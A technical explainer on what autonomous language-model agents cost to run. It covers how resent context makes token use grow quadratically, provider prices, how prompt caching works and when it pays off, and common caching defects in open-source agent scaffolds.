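# Compute efficiency in autonomous agents: caching, model choice, call frequency and the cost of self-improvement

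## How the cost of an agent's run adds up

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result. The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, builds the model's input, carries out the chosen action (running a command, opening a file, searching the web) and keeps a record of what has happened. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and companies use them for support requests, research and data analysis. Agents sometimes run unattended for days. Most reach their model over the internet through a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which bills for every call.

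A run can take dozens or hundreds of calls, and its price is hard to predict from the first call because later calls include everything that happened in the earlier ones.

### The loop and the bill

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary, the user's request goes into a prompt, and the model responds with a stream of output that may include a request for a tool. If it does, the agent runs the tool and collects the result. The scaffold then adds the output and the result to the end of the original prompt and sends it all to the model again. The cycle ends when the model signals that it has finished and writes a message to the user. A turn is one pass through this cycle, made up of one model call and the tool actions that follow from it. The context is all the text that the model receives in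 one call.

Providers measure text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives a rule of thumb of four characters, or three quarters of an English word, per token. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models split text differently from earlier ones and may need up to 35% more tokens for the same passage, according to Anthropic. The same document can therefore cost different amounts to read on two models with the same price per token.

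The three main prices are for fresh input, cached input and output. Fresh input is text the model processes from scratch. Cached input is text the provider processed in an earlier call, storing the result so that it can be reused at a discount. Output is what the model writes. OpenAI multiplies the tokens in each category by that category's rate and adds up the results, and Anthropic does much the same. Output costs the most because the model generates it one token at a time, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens. They come from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, both as of 21 November 2026, except those for the other three Claude models, which come from Anthropic's general price list as of 4 October.

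| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Output price ÷ cached price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | 200 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 | 50 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $0.10 | $5.00 | 50 |

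Much of an agent's input is text that no person typed. Tool descriptions count as input on every call, and Anthropic puts those for its browser tools at about 6,600 tokens and those for its computer-operation tools at about 4,500. The results that tools return also count as input. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, and a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000.

### Why long runs read so much

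Suppose the first call contains S tokens (instructions, tool descriptions, the task itself) and every turn adds d more (the model's output plus whatever the tools return). If the scaffold resends the whole history each time, turn 1 reads S tokens, turn 2 reads S + d, turn 3 reads S + 2d, and turn k reads S + (k − 1)d. Over n turns the model therefore reads

nS + d(0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)) = nS + d·n(n − 1)/2 tokens.

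With S = 10,000, d = 2,000 and n = 50, the first term is 500,000 and the second is 2,000 × 1,225 = 2,450,000, for a total of 2.95 million tokens. Only 108,000 of these are distinct text (the opening 10,000 plus 49 additions of 2,000), so the model processes each distinct token about 27 times on average.

Text costs more than the average if it enters the context early in the run, and less if it enters late. If the agent in this example opened one of those 125,000-token papers on turn 10, the paper would stay in the context for all 40 remaining turns and add 5 million tokens to the total, more than everything else in the run combined. The same paper would add 625,000 tokens if the agent opened it on turn 45.

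This growth is quadratic, though people often call it exponential, Bai and colleagues among them. OpenAI also describes the data that Codex sends over a conversation as quadratic, InfoQ reports. If the growth were exponential, every turn would raise the running total by the same percentage. In the example, turn 10 raises it by 17% and turn 50 by less than 4%. Doubling the run from 50 turns to 100 raises the total from 2.95 million to 10.9 million tokens, a factor of 3.7 (the factor approaches four as the S term becomes negligible). The total is fairly easy to reduce if the second half of the job doesn't need the history of the first. Two separate runs of 25 turns read 1.7 million tokens between them, a little over half of what the single run of 50 reads.

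The formula is a simplification because real turns vary in size, and many scaffolds shorten or summarise old history before it fills the context, after which the total grows roughly linearly. But it shows why small examples of agent costs can mislead. An example on Anthropic's price page is a one-hour coding session with Claude Opus 5 that uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens and costs $0.705, including a small charge for running time. The agent above passes 50,000 input tokens on its fourth turn.

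If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens that each turn adds, it produces 25,000 output tokens over the 50 turns, which cost $1.00 at the November price of GPT-6.2 Astra. Without a cached price, the 2.95 million input tokens would add $23.60 at $8 per million. With the cached price, 108,000 fresh tokens cost $0.86 and 2.84 million cached tokens cost $1.14, bringing the run to about $3.00. This total leaves out the somewhat higher price that both companies charge when text is first stored. The discount lowers the cost of each rereading, but the total still grows quadratically.

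### Where the money goes

The largest set of measurements comes from Bai and colleagues, who tested eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from GitHub with tests that check whether a fix works. Each model tried each task four times, for a total of 16,000 runs. All runs used OpenHands, an open scaffold that carries the full history forward unchanged. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-Coder. Most of them have successors by now, so the patterns are more reliable than the exact figures.

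On average, a task took 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code and 1,200 times as many as a multi-round chat about code. Nearly all of the extra tokens are input. But fixing a bug in a large repository would also take a person longer than answering a question about it, so the ratio doesn't measure how much the loop itself wastes.

Bai and colleagues split Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs into phases. Setup (planning, reproducing the bug) took about 10% of the turns, exploring the code 30%, fixing it 34%, validating the fix 17% and closing out 10%. Cached input was the largest category in every phase, in both tokens and dollars. In one run they traced turn by turn, the cost of cached input rose slowly and steadily, with spikes on top whenever the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote a long script.

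They add that an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a cached one, which makes the dominance of cached input sound remarkable, but the correct ratio for the model in question, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is 50. In October 2025 Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens and $0.30 per million cached tokens for it. Eighty is the ratio for GPT-5, at $10 and $0.125. The error doesn't affect the token counts, and the ranking in dollars should still hold as long as the dollar figures were calculated from the actual prices.

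The cost formulas in the paper's appendix also have problems. The GPT-5 formula prices cached input at 0.2 times the rate for fresh input, but the list prices printed beside it give a ratio of 0.1. The Claude formula subtracts cache reads from total input, bills the remainder at the fresh rate, and then adds a charge for cache writes. If the total already includes cache writes, as it does when Anthropic adds up input, the formula charges for them twice. That would understate cached input's share of the cost, so the main finding probably holds, but the paper's token counts are more reliable than its dollar figures.

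In a later experiment, *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) ran a newer model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five tasks from the same benchmark. This time, by contrast, output accounted for 51.1% of the spending, although it made up only 2.7% of the tokens. Fresh input accounted for 13.4% of the spending, which leaves about 35% for cached input.

The shares imply that Kimi K3's output, like Sonnet 4.5's, cost about 50 times as much per token as its cached input. The difference in shares therefore comes from the mix of tokens, not the prices. At that price ratio, cached input costs more in total than output only when an agent reads more than about 50 cached tokens for each output token. Smékal's runs read about 35. The Sonnet 4.5 runs must have read more than 50, which longer histories or larger tool results could explain.

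Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of cached input by 75% when it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. According to iGeeksBlog's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs*, the company estimated that typical bills would fall by around 25% and those for highly agentic work by up to about 45%. These estimates imply that cached input had made up about a third of a typical bill (25% divided by 75%) and up to about 60% of a highly agentic one (45% divided by 75%). Bai and colleagues' picture therefore fitted the heaviest users of agents until the cut. For a user whose cached input had been 60% of the bill, it is now about 27%. At the November price of Claude Fable 5.2, output would account for about 69% of the cost of Smékal's mix of tokens, and cached input for about 12%.

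Smékal concludes that trimming the input addresses a minority of the cost and that cutting the number of turns addresses most of it. Input was only narrowly a minority in these figures, at 48.9% of the cost. The conclusion about turns holds under any price list, because removing a turn saves its cost in every category. Across the solved runs, the number of turns and the cost correlated at 0.95 on a logarithmic scale.

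### Runs that differ, and spending that buys nothing

Bai and colleagues ran eight models on 500 tasks, four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest. Their most quoted figure, that one run of a task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another, is the most extreme case among these roughly 4,000 sets of four runs.

Smékal ran each setup 15 times and found that the cost of identical runs typically varied by a factor of 1.34 (a geometric standard deviation, so roughly two thirds of runs fall between the typical cost divided by 1.34 and the typical cost times 1.34). If costs follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most expensive of four such runs should cost a little under twice as much as the cheapest, which is very close to what Bai and colleagues found with other models. On the same assumption, a thirtyfold gap would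 practically never occur. Gaps of that size presumably come from runs that went wrong, by stopping too early or repeating the same steps. Operators can expect costs to vary by a factor of two, but the possibility of a thirtyfold gap is a reason to put a limit on every run.

Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost and compared accuracy across the ranks. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then stopped rising. The expensive runs also contained far more repeated actions, with the agent viewing and editing the same files again. In the costlier models, around half of all file actions were repeats.

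Comparing runs of the same task rules out the explanation that hard tasks both cost more and fail more. But failure can still cause the spending as easily as the other way round, because an agent that has misunderstood a bug will keep trying, which costs money. The result therefore doesn't show that a larger budget is useless to an agent that is on the right track, only that a high bill is no sign of careful work and, if anything, is a mild warning that the run is going badly.

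Some of the difference comes from the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used an average of over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The gap remained when Bai and colleagues looked only at the 230 tasks that all eight models solved, so it did not come from some models attempting harder problems. Kimi-K2 used the most tokens and had the lowest accuracy of the eight.

### Forecasting the bill

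Human estimates of a task's difficulty weakly predict how many tokens an agent will use. SWE-bench Verified includes experts' estimates of how long each fix would take a professional developer, and Bai and colleagues compared these with the tokens agents used. The rank correlation was 0.32 (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none). Of the tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average task estimated at over an hour, and 11.1% of the over-an-hour tasks took fewer tokens than the average under-15-minute task.

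The agents' own forecasts were not much better. Before any work began, Bai and colleagues gave each model the task and its usual tools, and asked it to explore the repository and estimate the tokens needed for a fix, without making the fix. Every model guessed too low, especially for input tokens. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on output tokens, which explains about 15% of the variation. For input tokens, the best was 0.38, for Kimi-K2. The instructions included a worked example with an estimate of 1.27 million tokens, which might have biased the estimates towards that number. When the researchers removed the example for two models, the underestimates got worse.

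Forecasting a task also costs money. GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many tokens for its estimate as for the task itself, and Sonnet 4.5 used 32% as many. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens for the forecast as for the task.

The guesses may have been low because they didn't account for resending. A forecaster who adds up the files the agent will probably need counts each file once, but each file is billed again on every later turn. The guesses fell furthest short on input, which is consistent with this explanation.

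Smékal predicted a task's cost by running it instead of asking about it. Runs of four tasks are used to learn how cost varies with the wording of the prompt and with thinking effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting. A single cheap run of a fifth task, at $0.11, is then used to estimate that task's general cost level. This run reduced the median prediction error for the fifth task from 161% to 36%, and ten such runs reduced it to 25%. To be 90% sure of covering the true cost after one run, the operator has to budget 1.9 times the prediction. The correlation between predicted and actual cost was 0.72.

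That is far better than the agents' guesses, but the probe is a complete attempt at the task. Most attempts at these five tasks succeeded, so for a one-off job, the work is usually done by the time the forecast is available. The method makes sense for recurring jobs, such as a nightly run from the same base prompt.

### How the wording of a task changes the cost

Smékal's experiment mainly tested how much difference a fuller task description makes. Each of the five tasks had a full specification in eight sections, 563 to 938 tokens long, and a series of versions with parts missing. The shortest version, at 109 to 149 tokens, kept only a header and a "user story" (a few sentences on who needs what and why). Two other prompts lacked this structure. One was the raw output of the failing test, and the other was the finished solution with an instruction to apply it. Smékal ran all twelve prompts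 at three levels of thinking effort, 15 times each.

Cutting the full specification down to the user story saved a few hundred tokens in the prompt but raised the cost of the run by 29.7% and the number of turns by 16.4%. Cost rose on all five tasks, by 13%, 16%, 21%, 24% and 115%. With so few tasks, the average cost increase is uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from 5% to 59%, and its 95% interval just includes zero.

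Removing a single section made no measurable difference in most cases. The exception was the acceptance scenarios, which describe concrete cases in the form "given this, when that happens, then the result is so". Without them, the agent took 7% more turns. Apart from the prompt that gave the answer away, the raw test output was the cheapest prompt at low effort on four of the five tasks, although it shows only what fails and explains nothing. Smékal takes this to mean that being concrete about which cases have to pass saves money, and that a tidy document has little value by itself.

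Prompt wording had less effect on cost when the model used more effort. The most expensive prompt cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest at low effort and 1.61 times as much at maximum effort. The effort setting had a larger effect than wording, raising the average cost of a run from $0.12 at low effort to $0.56 at maximum. Better wording did not make costs more predictable, since identical runs differed by about the same factor under every prompt.

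None of the cuts measurably changed how often the agent solved the task. But four of the five tasks had solve rates of 98% or more, so a better prompt had little room to improve them. Averages can also miss differences between settings. On one task, the agent at low effort with only the raw issue text solved the problem in 47% of runs, against 99% at the higher settings. A run at that setting may be cheap, but it takes about two runs on average to get one fix.

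### Cost per solved task

For that reason, the useful measure is the cost per solved task, which is the spending on all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of tasks solved. The example of two hypothetical agents that each attempt the same 100 tasks once shows how much this measure can differ from the cost per call.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $0.02 | $0.10 |
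| Calls per attempt | 40 | 12 |
| Cost per attempt | $0.80 | $1.20 |
| Total spending | $80 | $120 |
| Tasks solved | 25 | 80 |
| Cost per solved task | $3.20 | $1.50 |

Agent A's list price is one-fifth of Agent B's, and it costs a third less per attempt. But it costs more than twice as much per solved task, because it needs more calls and fails more often, neither of which is reflected in the cost per call.

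If every attempt had the same independent one-in-four chance of success, retrying failed tasks would not lower Agent A's cost per solved task. It would need four attempts on average, at $0.80 each, which again comes to $3.20. In practice, retrying would probably raise the cost, because failures cluster on certain tasks. The study by Bai and colleagues included 100 of the 500 tasks that none of the eight models solved, and on tasks like those another attempt would usually add to the cost and fail again.

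Those attempts were also expensive. Every model tended to use more tokens on the 100 tasks that none could solve than on the 230 that all could. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2. An operator who averages the cost of successful runs only, which is easy to do by accident, will leave out the runs that tend to cost the most.

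Cost per solved task requires a reliable way to tell whether a task is solved, which benchmarks with tests have but much office work lacks. It also treats all solved tasks as equally valuable, so an agent that solves the easy ones and fails quickly on the rest can score very well while leaving most of the work undone. When two agents solve very different numbers of tasks, it helps to compare the extra cost with the number of extra tasks solved. Agent B costs $40 more than Agent A and solves 55 more tasks, which is about 73 cents for each extra task.

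## Prompt caching and how it lowers the price of repeated text

The cached price matters so much in the 50-turn example because nearly all the input is repeated text. The discount comes from prompt caching, in which the provider stores the model's work on the start of a prompt (a cache write) and reuses it when a later prompt opens with the same text (a cache read). The model still writes a new response every time, so prompt caching differs from storing finished answers for reuse.

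### What the provider stores

On each call, a model first processes the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates its output one token at a time. Prompt caching shortens only the prefill.

Both phases depend on attention, which lets earlier words affect how a model processes later ones. As OpenAI explains it, each attention layer turns every token into three lists of numbers called the query, key and value. The query represents what context is relevant to the token, the key represents what the token is, and the value holds the information it can pass on. The model scores a token's query against the keys of the tokens before it, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the values in proportion to those weights. The next layer repeats the process on the result. In "she sat by the river bank", for example, attention lets "river" shift the meaning of "bank"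 from finance to water.

To process later tokens, the model needs only the keys and values of earlier ones, so the provider can store these from every layer in a key-value cache and discard the rest. If the next prompt continues the sentence with "on a cloudy day", the model does the full computation only for the new words and compares their queries with the stored keys. Models already reuse keys and values this way while generating output within a single call. With prompt caching, the provider keeps them after the call ends.

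The stored numbers are only valid if everything before them stays the same. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. From the second layer on, they also depend on the tokens before it, because the first layer has mixed in information from those tokens. If someone replaces "river" with "savings", the stored keys and values for "bank" are wrong, and so are those for every word after it. The words before the change are unaffected, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only an identical start, or prefix, can be reused. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tells customers that a match has to begin at the first token and that matching passages in the middle of a prompt don't count.

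Agents suit this arrangement well because the scaffold normally adds new text at the end.

### Lengths, lifetimes and prices

The table gives cache prices as multiples of the normal input price. The prices come from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* as of 5 December 2026, from OpenAI as of 23 November, and from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* as of 30 November.

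| Model | Write, standard lifetime | Write, long lifetime | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.025 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.25 | 2.5 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1.25 from 12 January 2027 | – | 0.05 |

These multipliers change often. Claude Sonnet 5.5's cached price fell from $0.20 per million tokens in early October to $0.10 now. A cached read still costs 0.1 times the input price on most older Claude models and most OpenAI models from GPT-5.6 on. DeepSeek has the lowest ratio. According to the blog post *DeepSeek v4.1 Flash is here with a new price*, the company charges $0.003 per million cached tokens outside peak hours, a fiftieth of its $0.15 price for fresh input.

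Standard cache entries last five minutes at Anthropic and at least 30 minutes at OpenAI, and each reuse extends them at no extra charge. Anthropic counts the lifetime from the start of a request, so if a response takes four minutes, the next call has to start within about one minute to reuse the entry. Longer-lived entries last one hour at Anthropic and at least 12 hours at OpenAI, where reuse doesn't restart the 12-hour clock. Google also charges for storage, at $0.50 per million tokens per hour for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026.

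To be cached, a prompt must have at least 1,024 tokens on current OpenAI models, 512 on the newest Claude models, and 4,096 on Claude Haiku 4.5. Google also gives a minimum of 4,096 for the Gemini 3 models. If a prompt is shorter than the minimum, Anthropic processes it at the normal price and returns no error.

### When a cache write pays for itself

Let w be the price of writing a text to the cache and r the price of reading it, both as multiples of the normal input price. If the text appears in one call and then in m later calls, it costs w + rm with caching and 1 + m without. Caching is cheaper when

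w + rm < 1 + m, or equivalently m > (w − 1)/(1 − r).

With w = 1.25 and r = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.28, so one reuse is enough. Two calls then cost 1.35 instead of 2, and ten calls cost 2.15 instead of 10. Text that is never reused costs 25% more than it would without caching. The formula also works for averages, so caching saves money if the agent will reuse the text more than 0.28 times on average.

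The long lifetimes need two reuses to break even, because the threshold rises to about 1.1 at Anthropic and 1.6 at OpenAI. They suit agents that pause. Suppose an agent on Claude waits 20 minutes for a person to reply. With the five-minute cache, it must then write its whole context again, which costs an extra 1.25 − r per token. With the one-hour cache, it pays an extra 0.75 per token at the start and can read everything back after the pause. For text already in the context, a single such pause makes the one-hour cache cheaper. The gap between scheduled calls that wake an idle agent can also easily exceed the short lifetime.

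The 50-turn run contains 108,000 tokens of distinct text, which the provider writes to the cache once. The other 2,842,000 tokens are repeats. At a read price of 0.1, the input costs as much as

108,000 × 1.25 + 2,842,000 × 0.1 = 135,000 + 284,200 ≈ 419,000 fresh tokens

instead of 2.95 million, a saving of 86%. A read price of 0.05 brings the total to 277,000 (91% saved), and the 0.025 of Claude Fable 5.2 brings it to 206,000 (93%). In the last case, writes make up about two thirds of the input cost, so even free cache reads would lower the total only to 135,000.

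The earlier estimate of $3.00 for this run on GPT-6.2 Astra left out the extra charge for writing to the cache. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists cache writes for that model at $10 per million tokens, compared with $8 for fresh input, which raises the estimate to about $3.22.

### Measured savings

*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saves an agent that does research on the web. The agent answered questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 doctoral-level tasks. Each of four models ran 40 sessions under each of four conditions, and every session began with 10,000 tokens of instructions.

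To control what the provider could reuse, Lumer and colleagues inserted random identifiers into the prompts. Each identifier was new, so nothing after it could match an earlier prompt. The baseline prompts began with an identifier, which prevented all caching. The first caching strategy used no identifiers, so the provider could cache everything. The second placed one after the instructions, so the provider could reuse only the instructions. The third placed one after the instructions and another after every tool result. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the reduction in cost, and the second is the reduction in the delay before the first token of the response. A negative second figure means that the response started later.

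| Model | Cache everything | Instructions only | Exclude tool results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 79.3% / 9.5% | 81.4% / 10.5% | 79.6% / 13.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.8% / 21.8% | 78.5% / 22.9% | 78.1% / 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3% / 6.0% | 41.4% / 6.1% | 27.8% / −2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 47.8% / −8.8% | 45.9% / 30.9% | 46.8% / 28.1% |

The abstract reports a 13–31% improvement in delay, which leaves out Gemini's 6%. GPT-4o saved less money than GPT-5.2 because OpenAI discounted GPT-4o's cached input by only 50%. Gemini had the same 90% discount as GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5, but Google's automatic caching didn't guarantee a cache hit.

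Caching everything slowed GPT-4o by 8.8%, while the two selective strategies made it about 30% faster. Lumer and colleagues think the provider spent time storing tool results that no later session would use. That is plausible, but the evidence for a slowdown is weak. It appeared on only one of the four models, the oldest. In a side experiment with 500-token prompts, which are too short to cache, three of the models were 10–18% slower than their baselines, a larger slowdown than GPT-4o's 8.8%, and the researchers attributed this to variation between servers.

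The third strategy is also hard to tell apart from the second. If the identifier after the instructions changes with every request, nothing after it can match, whether or not more identifiers follow. The two strategies should then perform about equally, and the 14-point difference between them on Gemini would roughly indicate how noisy the cost figures are.

Lumer and colleagues recommend caching stable instructions but not tool results. That advice fits their sessions, in which the instructions made up most of the cost. With GPT-5.2, caching only the instructions at a 90% discount saved 81%, so the instructions must have accounted for about nine tenths of the original cost. The sessions also seem to have been short. In a variant with 50,000 tokens of instructions, a typical GPT-5.2 session cost $0.253 without caching, which at the price of the time would pay for the model to read those instructions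 fewer than three times.

In the 50-turn run, by contrast, the opening 10,000 tokens make up only 17% of the input. Caching only those tokens would save 15%, while caching everything would save 86%. The agent resends tool results on its next turn, even though they may be useless to other sessions. OpenAI advises developers of multi-turn applications to preserve the growing history, because reusing it can save more than reusing the instructions.

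The paper also suggests making the system prompt (the standing instructions) as large as practical, confusing the percentage saved with the amount spent. Savings on GPT-5.2 reached 89% with 50,000 tokens of instructions, but a longer prompt still costs more than a shorter one with the same hit rate, unless the shorter one is below the minimum length for caching.

How much caching reduces delay depends mostly on the length of the prompt. When OpenAI timed 2,300 prompts, caching made the first token arrive 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for those above 150,000.

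The discount also applies only when the provider finds the stored text. *Cache-Aware Prompt Compression* (Song, 2026) measured how often this happened on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026. Prefixes of 4,096 tokens or more were found on every repeat. A prefix of 2,053 tokens, about twice the minimum cacheable length for that model, was found on 53% of the first five repeats, 63% of the first ten and 83% of the first 30.

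The hit rates are cumulative, but Song treats the 83% as a plateau and infers that Anthropic keeps short prefixes in a less reliable kind of storage. The rates correspond to two or three misses in the first five calls, about four in the first ten and five in the first 30, so nearly all the misses came early. A short prefix that an agent uses hundreds of times would probably end up with a hit rate close to 100%. Few agents should run into these misses anyway, because their tool descriptions alone often exceed 4,000 tokens.

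### What breaks a cache

On Claude Fable 5.2, writing a token to the cache costs 50 times as much as reading it. If something forces the 50-turn agent to rewrite its whole context on turn 40, the provider charges the write price instead of the read price for 86,000 tokens. That one miss adds 51% to the cost of the run's input. If cached reads were priced at 0.1 times the base input price, it would add 24%. As cached reads have become cheaper, avoiding misses has become relatively more important.

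A classic mistake is to put the current time at the start of the instructions, so that no two prompts begin the same way. With automatic caching switched on, every call is then charged for a cache write, and none reads from the cache. The 50-turn run would cost the equivalent of 3.7 million fresh tokens, which is more than with no caching and nearly nine times as much as with caching that works. Putting the time at the end of the prompt solves this, as does giving only the date, if that is all the agent needs.

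Changes to the tools are nearly as damaging because both Anthropic and OpenAI place tool descriptions before the instructions and the conversation. Adding, removing or reordering a tool therefore invalidates the cache for everything after it. The cache can also be invalidated when the meaning stays the same, because some programming languages, including Go and Swift, may write out the fields of a data structure in a different order each time.

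To avoid this, developers can keep the full list of tools in the prompt and restrict which ones the model may call. OpenAI has a setting for this. On some newer models, both companies also let a scaffold add a tool partway through a conversation by appending its description at the end. Similarly, OpenAI says that when a user changes the working directory, Codex appends a message about the change and leaves the original text unchanged.

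Editing the conversation history invalidates the cache from the first changed token onward, whether the edit is summarising old turns, deleting tool results or dropping the oldest messages to make room. Changing the model's reasoning effort can also invalidate the cache, depending on the model. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for its coding agent Claude Code, each model has its own cache, so switching models means processing the whole context again.

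A request can also miss the cache even when its text matches an earlier one. At Anthropic, an entry becomes available only when the first response begins, so ten agents that start at the same moment with the same instructions will all miss. Anthropic also searches back through only 20 blocks of content for an earlier entry, so an agent that adds more than that in one turn can miss it. OpenAI keeps entries on individual machines, and when traffic exceeds about 15 requests per minute, it may send some requests to machines that don't have the entry.

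Caching code can stop working when the provider changes its rules. Before GPT-5.6, OpenAI stored prompts at regular intervals, so a long document followed by a different question each time still produced a partial match. Since GPT-5.6, OpenAI by default stores an entry that ends with the latest message, including the question, so a prompt with a different question doesn't match it. *Gpt-5.6 prompt caching fails on partial prefixes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that cache hits fell to zero after the upgrade. The price of about 40,000 tokens per question rose from $0.50 to $5 per million, and the developer went back to GPT-5.5. Explicitly marking the end of the shared text fixes the problem. Agents that only append messages don't have it.

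### Faulty caching in agent software

These mistakes are common in widely used software. In *Silent and Costly*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 148,947 accepted code changes from ten popular open-source agent projects, including OpenClaw, AutoGPT, OpenHands and Cline, and found 120 repairs to prompt caching.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model-name check | The code allows caching only for certain model names, and a new or renamed model fails the check | 37 |
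| Usage miscount | Caching works, but the software adds up or displays the token counts wrongly | 23 |
| Prefix reassembly | The scaffold rebuilds the start of the prompt differently on each call | 15 |
| Changing value | The prefix contains a timestamp or random identifier | 13 |
| Unstable formatting | The same content comes out as different text | 10 |
| Incompatible marker | The request contains a caching instruction that the provider rejects | 10 |
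| Changes between turns | The scaffold edits history that an earlier turn had cached | 9 |
| Misplaced marker | The caching instruction sits on text that changes | 3 |

The largest group of caching failures comes from the agent's code rather than the prompt's text. Cline, a coding agent, enabled caching only for models whose names started with "claude" or contained "anthropic". When a Gemini model was renamed, it no longer passed this check and caching stopped. Hermes-Agent's scaffold reassembled the system prompt on every turn, which raised costs by roughly 75%.

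Of the 120 defects, 12 caused a crash and the other 108 caused no error. In those 108 cases the agent kept giving correct answers, and in 86 of them the only symptom was higher cost or longer delay. In the other 22, the usage figures were wrong, so a developer who checked them would have been misled. The true share of silent defects is probably above 90%, because the study could include only defects that someone had noticed and fixed, and crashes are much easier to notice.

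Zhang and colleagues classify 68% of the repairs as small, local edits, such as looking up whether a model supports caching instead of checking its name. They also built a detector, CacheLint, which combines ordinary code analysis with questions to a language model and a dated table of what each provider supports. It found 94 of the 120 known defects, but they had derived its rules from those same defects. In a better test, on 571 other projects, 32 of its 37 warnings were correct. By the time of the paper, maintainers had confirmed 21 of these defects and fixed 18, including one in an official Anthropic software library. CacheLint can't detect faults that show up only when someone compares successive prompts, so those projects contained at least 32 defects.

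Tests of an agent's answers will not reveal these faults, so operators have to check the hit rate, which is cached tokens divided by all input tokens. For comparison, the 50-turn run should reach 96% under the first section's formula, and OpenAI describes one multi-turn agent with a rate above 90%. In Anthropic's reports, the "input_tokens" field counts only text that was neither read from the cache nor written to it, so the total is that field plus the separate fields for cache reads and cache writes.

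### When a shorter prompt costs more

Removing text from a prompt always lowers the cost of the next call when caching is not used, but with caching it can raise the cost of the whole run, because everything after the removed text must be written to the cache again.

Suppose an agent deletes an old tool result of x tokens, and y tokens of later history follow it. The provider has to write those y tokens again, which costs (w − r)y more than reading them. In return, each call saves rx. Counting the call right after the deletion, the agent needs more than

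(w − r)/r × y/x

further calls to come out ahead. The first factor is 11.5 at a read price of 0.1, 24 at 0.05 and 49 at 0.025.

If an agent deletes a 2,000-token result from ten turns ago, y is 20,000 and y/x is 10. The deletion saves money only after 115 calls at a read price of 0.1, and after 490 on Claude Fable 5.2. If the agent deletes a 125,000-token research paper ten turns after opening it, y/x is 0.16 and the deletion pays for itself by the second call, or by the eighth on Fable 5.2. Scaffolds that delete small items every few turns are therefore likely to lose money. Zhang and colleagues found a case in OpenClaw, which removed images from the history after three turns and so kept rewriting text it had already cached.

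Summarising a long history pays off sooner because little text has to be cached again. If an agent condenses 100,000 tokens of history into 5,000, writing the summary costs as much as 25,000 fresh input tokens, because output costs five times as much as fresh input on the Claude and GPT models above. Caching the summary adds the equivalent of another 6,250. If cache reads cost 0.1 times the fresh input price, the agent saves money overall from the fifth call after the summary. At 0.05 times, it takes until the eighth call, and at 0.025 times, until the fifteenth. This assumes that the model reads the old history from the cache to write the summary, and that the agent doesn't have to look up lost details again. A summary near the end of a task will usually cost more than it saves, unless the context window is nearly full.

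A prompt can also become too short to cache. OpenAI calculates that if ten requests share the same opening and cached tokens are read at 0.1 times the normal input price, extending an opening of 221 tokens or more to the 1,024-token minimum saves money. At 0.05 times the normal price, the same formula gives a threshold of 175 tokens. The added text should be useful, such as worked examples.

Dedicated compression software raises the same problem on a larger scale. Most methods in the research literature shorten a document differently for each question, keeping only what is relevant to it, so the start of the prompt never repeats. If such a method shortens the text by a factor of c, every call costs 1/c of the original price. Leaving the full text in the cache costs w + r(N − 1) over N calls, which is less when

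N > (w − r)/(1/c − r).

When a cached read costs 0.1 times the normal input price, caching the full text is cheaper than compressing it by a factor of two from the third call onward, and cheaper than compressing it by a factor of six from the 18th. Caching is never cheaper than compression by a factor of ten or more, because the compressed text then costs no more than a cached read. Song derives an equivalent rule but adds that a smaller write premium would lower this limit from ten to four. That can't be right, because the limit is 1/r, where r is the read price, and doesn't depend on the write price. Recent cuts in the read price have raised the limit to 20 for GPT-6.2 and 40 for Claude Fable 5.2.

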